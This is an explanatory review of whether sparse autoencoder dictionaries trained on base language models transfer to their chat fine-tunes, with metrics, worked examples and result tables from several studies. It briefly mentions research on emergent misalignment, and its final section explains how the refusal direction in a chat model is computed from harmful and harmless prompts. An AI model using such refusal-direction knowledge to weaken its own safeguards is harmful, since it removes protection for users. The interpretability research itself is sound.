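# Transferring sparse dictionaries between base and fine-tuned models

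## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Python code or mathematical notation, so dictionaries have become a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Each dictionary is trained on activations from one model. Developers often then fine-tune that model to chat, to work in a special domain or to reason at length, and each round of fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the activations. A dictionary transfers if it still works, unchanged, on a model other than the one it was trained on.

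### Activations and the models that produce them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, it passes a vector through a stack of layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 numbers and there are 26 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single layer adds only a small fraction of the total, so a large error in one layer's output may do little harm, but even a small error in the stream can disrupt all the later layers.

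A base model has been pretrained on large amounts of text and continues whatever text it is given. To make a chat model, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of instructions and good answers, then usually train it on human preferences. They also wrap conversations in a template of special markers that show whose turn it is. A reasoning-trained model has had further training, by reinforcement learning or on another model's reasoning traces, to write out long reasoning before it answers. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the architecture, so a dictionary for layer 12 of the base model will accept vectors from layer 12 of the chat model without any adjustment. It will always return an output, but that doesn't guarantee the output is any good.

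### How the dictionary works

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions on any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

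Take an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $d$. The encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

and the decoder turns the result back into an activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each $z_i$ is zero or positive. Each index $i$ corresponds to one latent, which has an encoder row and a decoder direction $d_i$. The encoder row determines when the latent is active and how strongly, and the latent adds $d_i$ to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to the more common "feature" because it distinguishes what the dictionary learned from the concepts the model is thought to contain, since the two may differ.

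Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the loss pushes them toward zero. This penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, so dictionaries trained this way systematically underestimate them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that with a single latent, a target of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the reconstruction is 1/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the problem by dropping the penalty and replacing ReLU with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Another option, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold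 for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero.

The choice of activation function matters when the dictionary moves to another model. A TopK dictionary always uses at most $k$ latents, so any mismatch must appear as worse reconstruction. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries keep their thresholds from training, so on unfamiliar activations the number of active latents can also rise or fall.

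### A two-dimensional example

As an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a dictionary from the base model has three latents with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, TopK keeps only the largest positive value, and the biases are zero.

On some token, the base model's activation is $(5, 0)$. The three encoder values are 5, 0 and 3, so the first latent is selected because its value is the largest, and the reconstruction $5 \times (1, 0)$ is exact. Here are three ways fine-tuning might have moved that activation.

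| Activation | Active latent | Reconstruction | Share of squared length missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 0)$, base model | first, at 5 | $(5, 0)$ | 0% |
| $(3, 4)$ | third, at 5 | $(3, 4)$ | 0% |
| $(3, -4)$ | first, at 3 | $(3, 0)$ | 64% |
| $(4, 3)$ | third, at 4.8 | $(2.88, 3.84)$ | 8% |

The points $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ are equally far from the original activation and make the same angle with it, so a direct comparison of base and fine-tuned activations would show the two changes to be equally large. Yet the dictionary rebuilds one point perfectly and loses most of the other. Reconstruction depends on whether a few latents in positive amounts can add up to the new activation, regardless of how far it moved.

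In the last row, no latent points along $(4, 3)$, so if fine-tuning had created a new concept there, the dictionary would have no entry for it. The third latent is still close enough to cover 92% of it. Real dictionaries have tens of thousands of directions, with perhaps a hundred active at once, so near misses like this are probably much more common than clear failures like $(3, -4)$.

### Measuring a reconstruction

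Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of active latents per token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0$. L0 does not measure reconstruction accuracy, but accuracy figures are hard to interpret without it, because a dictionary that can use more latents can nearly always reconstruct activations more accurately. A transferred dictionary that needs twice the L0 of another dictionary to reach the same accuracy therefore does not perform as well.

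Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{FVU} = 1 - \text{explained variance}.$$

FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than predicting the mean activation has an FVU of 1. FVU can exceed 1 on activations unlike those in training.

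Both figures weight every direction by its variance, and in many models one direction has nearly all of it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of that variance lay along the first principal component. The dictionaries reconstructed that component almost perfectly and missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions. A dictionary can therefore appear to transfer flawlessly just because it reconstructs the dominant direction well. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, the overall FVU understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1 - w_1)$, which is 100 when the share is 99%.

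FVU also takes no account of what the model does with the activation. To find out, researchers splice the dictionary in: they run the model, replace the real activation at one layer with the reconstruction, and let the remaining layers carry on. Write $\text{CE}$ for the model's average next-token loss (cross-entropy). Then

$$\text{splice loss} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}},$$

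$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zeroed}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $\text{CE}_{\text{zeroed}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that always outputs zeros.

Loss recovered tends to make a dictionary look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does better. Suppose the clean loss is 2.0, the zeroed loss 10.0 and the spliced loss 2.4. Loss recovered is then 95%, but the rise of 0.4 makes the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, about 50% worse. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, yet splicing in its reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained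 with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The splice loss itself is a safer measure, but it averages over all tokens in the test text. If fine-tuning taught a model to refuse harmful requests and the test text contains few such requests, a dictionary could fail to capture the change while the splice loss barely rises.

None of these measures establishes that the latents correspond to anything in the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could rebuild every activation perfectly and have no structure at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested dictionaries on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Dictionaries of four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the types found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly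 all of them among the most frequent. On real activations, dictionaries with components tied to random values explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, call good reconstruction at a given sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". In a transfer test, then, bad reconstruction is strong evidence of failure, but the latents may have changed meaning even when reconstruction is good.

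### What a transfer test varies

Any such test involves three choices: which model the dictionary came from, which model it is applied to, and what text is used. Changing two of them at once makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose someone trains a dictionary on a base model's activations on web pages, then applies it to the chat model's activations on conversations and finds a higher FVU. The new weights might be responsible, or conversations might be harder for that dictionary to reconstruct in either model.

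Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two by changing one thing at a time, in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families:

| Dictionary from | Applied to | Text | What the row adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | base model | web text | the starting point |
| base model | base model | conversations | a change of text only |
| base model | chat model | conversations | the change of weights |
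| chat model | chat model | conversations | the native standard |

The difference between the first two rows is the drop in the dictionary's performance from changing the text, and the difference between the second and third is the drop from changing the weights. The design omits the case of a base dictionary applied to a chat model on web text, which would show whether the drop from changing the weights depends on the text. The reverse direction, from chat model to base model, needs a separate table.

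Both models must also process the same tokens if the aim is to isolate the effect of the weights. Many evaluations use responses that the fine-tuned model wrote, which is realistic because people use such models that way. But the base model would have written something else, so if each model is compared on its own output, the text differs as well as the weights.

The table's last row is included because a dictionary has some reconstruction error even on the model it was trained on. Suppose a base dictionary has an FVU of 0.20 on the chat model. If a native dictionary, trained on the chat model itself, gets 0.19 on the same text at the same L0, transfer has added almost no error and the chat model's activations are just hard to reconstruct. If the native dictionary gets 0.08, most of the error comes from using the base dictionary instead of a native one. Comparing with the base dictionary's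 FVU on the base model can't distinguish these cases, because the two models' activations may differ in how hard they are to reconstruct.

A native dictionary is a fair standard for a transferred one only if the two were trained comparably, and often they weren't. Galichin and colleagues trained their base dictionaries on 2 billion tokens but, for lack of compute, their chat dictionaries on only 0.5 billion. Their native standard is therefore probably too lenient, and transferred dictionaries probably fall somewhat further short of a comparably trained native one than the results suggest. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat-model dictionaries on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in the chat template. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, started from the base dictionaries and tuned them on responses that the chat models had generated. This tuning makes it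 easier to compare the two dictionaries latent by latent, but the tuned dictionary derives from the base one, so it cannot show what training from scratch would have found.

### Why it matters

Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute and storage because they are wide, need activations from billions of tokens, and normally cover only one layer each. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Repeating this for every fine-tuned model would be impractical. If dictionaries transfer, one set trained on a base model can be used for all its fine-tuned versions.

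The other reason is scientific. If a dictionary keeps working after fine-tuning, that is some evidence that the fine-tuned model still builds its activations from the old parts. Several recent studies assume this and use a fixed dictionary to measure how a model changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) passes every checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run through the same dictionary and records how much each latent's average activation rises or falls. *From Weights to Features* (2026) treats a frozen dictionary as a "fixed coordinate system" for changes in a model that learns one task after another. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that because the dictionary stays the same, any change in the latents must reflect a real change in the model.

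That is correct, but the converse doesn't hold. In the toy example, fine-tuning moved an activation from $(5, 0)$ to $(3, -4)$. With the frozen dictionary, the first latent falls from 5 to 3, but the larger part of the change, the 4 units downward, appears only in the reconstruction error. A study that tracks latents through fine-tuning therefore needs to report that error as well.

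## Does a dictionary trained on a base model work on its chat version, and the reverse?

A dictionary trained on a base model usually works on the chat version, though how well depends on the measure. In most model pairs tested, a base dictionary spliced into the chat model disturbs its predictions about as little as one trained on the chat model, but it leaves noticeably more of the activation variance unexplained. Researchers have tested transfer from chat to base less often, and the results are less consistent.

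### The first direct test

Interpretability researchers ran the first direct test in July 2024. They used two open models, Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B, along with the chat version of each. For each of the four models, they trained a ReLU dictionary on the residual stream at a middle layer (layer 16 in Mistral, layer 13 in Qwen). The Mistral dictionaries had about 131,000 latents and the Qwen dictionaries about 33,000. They trained all four on text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The researchers then ran each dictionary on both the base and chat versions of its model, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile.

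This design isolates the effect of the weights well, because both models in a pair processed ordinary documents with no chat template, and the two dictionaries differed only in which model produced their training activations. However, this means the native chat dictionary's training data included no conversations, the kind of text people use the chat model for.

The researchers left out outlier-norm tokens, which made up less than 1% of the total but which the transferred dictionaries could not reconstruct. They also tried a third pair, Gemma v1 2B, where transfer failed badly in both directions. These are the results for the other two pairs, with losses in nats (the unit of the natural logarithm):

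| Model | Dictionary | L0 | Clean loss | Splice loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | base | 95 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral base | chat | 72 | 1.51 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Mistral chat | chat | 101 | 1.70 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral chat | base | 126 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen base | base | 22 | 2.29 | 0.36 | 96.58% | 74.4% |
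| Qwen base | chat | 44 | 2.29 | 0.38 | 96.47% | 69.9% |
| Qwen chat | chat | 27 | 2.99 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen chat | base | 18 | 2.99 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |

### How good is 98.85%?

The headline result concerns the Mistral chat model. Its clean loss is 1.70, its loss with the base dictionary spliced in is 1.80, and its loss with the activations zeroed is 10.37, so the base dictionary recovers

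$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} = 98.85\%.$$

The native dictionary recovers 99.01%. The two dictionaries are almost indistinguishable on this measure, but comparing against a zeroing baseline is, as usual, a lenient test. Mistral's layers have no bias terms, so a vector of zeros stays zero all the way to the output, and the model gives every token the same probability. This produces the loss of 10.37, which is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the number of tokens in Mistral's vocabulary.

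Splicing in the base dictionary raises the loss by 0.10, and splicing in the native one raises it by 0.08. These figures come from rounded losses, and the percentages imply values closer to 0.100 and 0.086, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 10% and 9%. The transfer is therefore good here, at least for next-token prediction on documents, and this result doesn't depend on the flattering baseline.

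The base dictionary does worse than the native one in the other columns. It uses about a quarter more active latents per token (126 against 101), yet its unexplained variance is also about a quarter higher (39.1% against 30.8%). These differences should matter more than the extra 0.014 nats to someone who wants to read the latents and not just run the model through them.

### A worse reconstruction with a smaller loss

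On the Qwen chat model, the base dictionary reconstructs activations less accurately than the native one but, for unclear reasons, has a lower splice loss. It explains 59.2% of the variance, against 76.1% for the native dictionary, so it leaves about 1.7 times as much unexplained. Its splice loss is 0.24, against 0.43 for the native dictionary.

The clean losses suggest why. The Qwen chat model predicts the Pile much worse than the base model does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29), because fine-tuning moved it away from continuing ordinary documents. The base dictionary was trained on the base model, so its reconstruction may drop some of what fine-tuning added. If it does, the chat model will behave a little more like the base model and predict the Pile better. This offsets part of the damage from the reconstruction error, and the splice loss measures only the net effect. A dictionary can therefore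 score better on such text because it fails to represent what is specific to the chat model.

The same effect may have helped the base dictionary on Mistral, whose chat version also predicts the Pile less accurately than the base model does, though by a smaller margin.

The researchers' second experiment gives this explanation some support. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of short tasks for chat models, and had each chat model answer them by always choosing its most probable next token. They scored the prompts and answers separately, spliced in the dictionary only at the positions being scored, and again left out outlier-norm tokens.

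| Chat model | Text | Dictionary | L0 | Clean loss | Splice loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | prompts | chat | 95 | 3.25 | −0.08 | 62.6% |
| Mistral | prompts | base | 147 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 52.3% |
| Mistral | answers | chat | 168 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 54.4% |
| Mistral | answers | base | 190 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 49.7% |
| Qwen | prompts | chat | 31 | 4.20 | 2.35 | 67.1% |
| Qwen | prompts | base | 58 | 4.20 | −0.51 | 55.3% |
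| Qwen | answers | chat | 43 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66.6% |
| Qwen | answers | base | 30 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 57.0% |

The Qwen chat model predicts the user's prompts better with the base dictionary spliced in than with its real activations (splice loss −0.51). Chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what users will type, so pushing it back toward the base model can easily improve those predictions. On the answers, which the chat model wrote itself, the base dictionary loses its advantage, with a splice loss of 0.69 against 0.58 for the native dictionary. The two measures now agree on which dictionary is better.

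I would not put much weight on the smaller gaps in this table, such as 0.30 against 0.33, because they come from about 50 instructions. The explanation also does not account for why the native Qwen dictionary raises the loss on prompts by 2.35 nats, far more than on any other text, even though it explains a respectable 67.1% of the variance.

### Is one direction easier?

On Mistral, the chat dictionary does clearly worse on the base model than the base dictionary does on the chat model. On the base model, the chat dictionary has more than twice the splice loss of the native dictionary (0.28 against 0.12) and explains 15.5 points less variance. On the chat model, the base dictionary barely raises the splice loss and explains 8.3 points less variance than the native dictionary.

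Qwen doesn't fit the conclusion that base dictionaries are more general, because its chat dictionary transfers better by explained variance. The chat dictionary explains 4.5 points less variance on the base model than the base model's own dictionary does, while the base dictionary explains 16.9 points less on the chat model than the chat model's own.

In both pairs, the transferred dictionary uses more latents than it did on its own model in the direction that works better by explained variance, and fewer in the other direction. On Mistral, the base dictionary goes from 95 active latents to 126, and the chat dictionary from 101 to 72. On Qwen, the chat dictionary goes from 27 to 44, and the base dictionary from 22 to 18. A dictionary with fewer active latents tends to reconstruct less, so the asymmetry may depend more on how well each dictionary's learned biases suit the other model's activations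 than on which model it was trained on. Repeating the test at a fixed L0 would help separate these two explanations, although two pairs of models would still be too few to establish a general rule.

Splice loss on the Pile favors transfer from base to chat. A base dictionary can improve the chat model's predictions by making it more like the base model. A chat dictionary lacks this advantage because making the base model more like a chat model tends to worsen its predictions of ordinary documents.

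### Llama Scope and Gemma Scope

Two large dictionary releases later in 2024 also included tests of transfer from base to chat. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the instruction-tuned version on 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and spliced in the residual-stream dictionaries for all 32 layers, at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. They had converted the dictionaries from TopK to a fixed threshold after training, so L0 could change on the new model. They found no significant increase in L0 or splice loss except at the last layer.

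At layer 15, the wider dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the instruction-tuned model's by only 0.090, with the same L0. He and colleagues warn against concluding that the dictionary works better on the instruction-tuned model, which it wasn't trained on, because predictions in the chat setting may be more robust to small errors in the activations. Their check is good evidence that base dictionaries keep working at 31 of the 32 layers, a much wider range of depths than the July 2024 test covered. But it included no native dictionaries, so we can't tell how much better one would have done.

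The Gemma Scope check did compare base dictionaries with native ones. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31, in two widths, using as many tokens as for the corresponding base dictionaries (4 billion for the narrower width and 8 billion for the wider). They then had the chat model write 1,024 responses to prompts from the fine-tuning data of an earlier Google model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and spliced in dictionaries of both kinds. The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the native ones. Two of the July 2024 researchers also worked on Gemma Scope, so this replication covers a new model family but is not fully independent.

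The choice of text makes this result stronger than the similar one on the Pile. The chat model generated its responses at temperature 1, which means that it drew each token according to its own probabilities. Call the chat model's distribution over responses $p$ and the spliced model's distribution $q$. For text drawn from $p$, the expected splice loss over a whole response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 0.$$

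The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two models make the same predictions. On this text, a dictionary can't lower the average loss by making the chat model behave more like the base model, because any change in the predictions raises the average loss. When the base and native dictionaries score nearly the same here, they preserve the chat model's predictions nearly equally well. On text from any other source, the expected splice loss can be negative, and Lieberum and colleagues found that base dictionaries sometimes lowered the loss on user prompts. They give the same reason that applies to the Alpaca prompts.

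Even on the model's own responses, the gap between base and native dictionaries was larger in FVU than in loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base dictionary would miss the added features, which would raise its FVU but hardly change the loss. This fits the results, but aggregate reconstruction scores can't distinguish it from an explanation without new features, in which the old directions have shifted slightly and the base dictionary still approximates them well enough for prediction.

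A difference in the overall length of the activations does not explain the missing variance, at least in Gemma 2 9B. If it did, rescaling the chat model's activations to the base model's average length should close the gap. Rescaling lowered L0, the number of active latents, which suggests that the chat activations had been somewhat longer, but it made the trade-off between L0 and FVU very slightly worse.

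Lieberum and colleagues trained no chat dictionaries for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but they found that the base ones transferred well as measured by FVU. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a study of how to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model, adds a measurement of the loss. Its researchers needed the chat model because it answered the biology questions better, but only base dictionaries were available. On 409,000 tokens of web text, splicing in a base dictionary raised the loss by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model, and they concluded that the dictionary transfers.

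The difference is tiny, but a rise of 0.86 in loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. The dictionary considerably degraded the predictions of the model it was trained on, and the comparison shows that it degraded the other model's predictions about as much.

### Newer suites

The most direct recent test of transfer is in *DLM-Scope* (2026), on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that produces text by filling in masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained dictionaries on the base and instruction-tuned versions with identical settings, then spliced both kinds into the instruction-tuned model at six layers. They used a range of sparsity levels, so they could compare the dictionaries at similar L0. The base dictionaries transferred well at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but at layer 27, the deepest of the six, a gap in loss appeared between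 the two kinds. The result extends transfer to a model that generates text quite differently.

Google no longer relies on unchanged transfer for its own suite. In Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues provide a separate instruction-tuned variant of every dictionary. They start training each variant from the base dictionary, and cite the July 2024 test as a reason to expect that few latents will need replacing. They report that this speeds up training and makes the sparsity easier to control. A base dictionary only has to be close to a good chat dictionary to be a useful starting point, which is much easier than working on the chat model unchanged.

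*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, is a suite of dictionaries for seven models. Six of the models have dictionaries trained only on the base version, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, has dictionaries trained only on the instruction-tuned version, so the suite has no matched pair for testing transfer. One of its applications still depends on base latents staying meaningful while the weights change. To stop models from slipping into the wrong language mid-response, the team found latents in the base dictionary that respond to a particular language, then fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty whenever those latents' encoder values rose above their usual level on text in other languages.

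After ordinary fine-tuning, 0.81% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses unexpectedly switched to Chinese, compared with 0.22% when fine-tuning included a penalty on the latents that track Chinese. For Qwen3-8B, the penalty reduced the rate less, from 0.96% to 0.66%. The method would probably not have worked if those latents had stopped tracking Chinese early in fine-tuning. However, this is evidence about only a few prominent latents, and a dictionary could reconstruct the rest of the activation badly even if those latents still work.

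OpenAI used transfer in safety research for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which investigates why fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as incorrect advice, can make it misbehave much more broadly. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining documents, and then applied it to chat conversations in post-trained versions of the model. Both the weights and the text therefore differed from those used to train the dictionary. Because the dictionary is TopK and always has 64 active latents, a bad fit could show up only in the reconstruction error.

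*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Alibaba, describes dictionaries trained directly on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. If these reconstructed the 1.7B chat model's activations better or worse than the Qwen team's base dictionaries, the cause could be the model each set was trained on, but it could also be the architecture, sparsity or training data. The base dictionaries are TopK, with 50 or 100 active latents, and were trained on Alibaba's in-house pretraining data. The chat dictionaries are JumpReLU, with targets of 80 or 160, and were trained on educational web pages.

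## Is the loss in quality due to the changed model or to the changed text?

If a base dictionary trained on web text does badly on a chat model's conversations, the cause could be the new weights, the unfamiliar text or both. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the Qwen-Scope dictionary for layer 27 of the Qwen3-1.7B base model to the instruction-tuned version. On 549 test items that had ended in a refusal or a wrong answer, the dictionary explained only 50% of the variance on average. We can't tell from this figure alone how much of the loss is due to fine-tuning, because the dictionary might have done just as badly on the base model with the same items.

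A dictionary can also do badly on conversations without being transferred between models. In the July 2024 test, the Mistral chat model's native dictionary explained 69.2% of the variance on the Pile but only 54.4% on the model's own answers to Alpaca instructions. With the same model and dictionary, the change of text lowered the variance explained by 14.8 points, more than the 8.3-point gap between the base and native dictionaries on the Pile.

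### Changing the text, then the model

Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of the changed model and the changed text separately in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They trained TopK dictionaries on each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on each token. They took web text from SlimPajama, a cleaned-up pretraining dataset, and chat text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations.

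Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the base dictionary's FVU by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so about two-thirds of the loss in quality came from the changed text.

Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If FVU starts at 0.20, a rise of 5 percentage points takes it to 0.25, but a relative rise of 5% takes it only to 0.21. Percentage points seem more likely, because the charts plot FVU as a fraction and the simplest way to read a change from them is to subtract. A separate experiment on Qwen1.5-0.5B also found a drop of 5.4 points for a similar change of text. Either way, changing the text has about twice the effect of changing the weights.

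The text effect arises because the base dictionaries' training included few conversations, not because conversations are harder to reconstruct. On conversations, the transferred dictionaries' FVU ended up 7–8% above its starting value on web text and about 9% above that of the native chat dictionaries. The native dictionaries must therefore have done slightly better on conversations than the base dictionaries did on web text, even with a quarter as many training tokens.

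The 9% gap also can't be attributed to the changed model alone, because the native dictionaries were trained on both the right model and the right text. Their shorter training may matter less for this comparison than it first appears. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries need much less data than is usual to perform well on functional measures, while the match between latents from separate training runs keeps improving substantially with more data. The native dictionaries' FVU may therefore be close to what longer training would have given, even if their individual latents are less consistent across training runs.

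The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base and chat models more alike. This is a reasonable explanation for why changing the weights had little effect. It explains less well why changing the text had little effect, because they trained the Qwen dictionaries, like all the others, on SlimPajama, which contains few conversations.

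Alternatively, one direction may dominate the Qwen scores. Delisle and Tan found about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B along the first principal component. If that was also true here, FVU would have stayed low whatever happened in the other directions. However, Galichin and colleagues left out beginning- and end-of-text tokens, which may have removed much of this component.

The size of the weight effect can also depend on the text used to measure it. Galichin and colleagues used conversations, whereas the July 2024 test used web text and found a much larger effect. Moving the base dictionary from the base model to the chat model lowered explained variance by 7.2 points for Mistral and 15.2 points for Qwen1.5-0.5B. The older models and ReLU dictionaries may account for some of the difference. The web text may also matter because a chat model given raw documents without a chat template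 is being used outside the setting it was fine-tuned for.

### Training on conversations instead of web text

A dictionary trained on a base model's activations on conversations would help to separate the two advantages of a native dictionary. The researchers behind the July 2024 test trained one in a follow-up that November. They made four dictionaries for Qwen1.5-0.5B, using activations from either the base or the chat model, on either the Pile or LMSYS-Chat-1M. All four were ReLU dictionaries for layer 13 with about 33,000 latents, trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers wrapped all the text in the chat template, including the Pile documents, so the template's presence can't explain the differences. They tested the dictionaries on 20 samples of 2,048 tokens each:

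| Model | Training text | Test text | L0 | Splice loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat | conversations | conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 96.18% | 81.16% |
| chat | Pile | conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 95.07% | 75.42% |
| chat | Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 97.11% | 80.81% |
| chat | conversations | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 93.66% | 74.15% |
| base | conversations | conversations | 54 | 0.159 | 98.39% | 80.07% |
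| base | Pile | Pile | 56 | 0.274 | 98.07% | 79.33% |

All four dictionaries explain 79–81% of the variance on the kind of text they were trained on. When each of the chat model's two dictionaries is tested on the other's kind of text, it explains only 74–75%, despite using more latents. The loss is similar in both directions, which is further evidence that it comes from unfamiliar text rather than from one kind of text being much harder to reconstruct.

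In this model, however, the text affects explained variance less than the weights. On conversations, the chat model's Pile dictionary explains 5.7 points less of the variance than its conversation dictionary. In the July test, which used the same model, layer and dictionary width, the base dictionary explained 16.9 points less than the native one on the Pile. This is the opposite of what Galichin and colleagues found in their six models. The comparison isn't exact, because the July test used no chat template and the base dictionary had 18 active latents to the native one's 27. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the text will cause most of the loss in a new model.

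### The refusal direction

Average scores don't show whether a dictionary captures the concepts that matter in a chat model. The November study tested this with refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations can control refusal, so a good dictionary should be able to represent that direction.

To find this refusal direction, researchers run the chat model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They record the activation at the last token before the response, average it over each set and subtract:

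$$r = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{harmless}}].$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the template marker at the end of every prompt. The November study used 64 pairs of prompts.

The dictionary's version of the direction comes from the same calculation, with each activation replaced by its reconstruction:

$$\hat r = \mathbb{E}[\hat x_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat x_{\text{harmless}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(\mathbb{E}[z_i^{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[z_i^{\text{harmless}}]\right) d_i .$$

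The decoder bias cancels, so each latent contributes according to how much more active it is on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between $\hat r$ and $r$, which is 1 when they point the same way.

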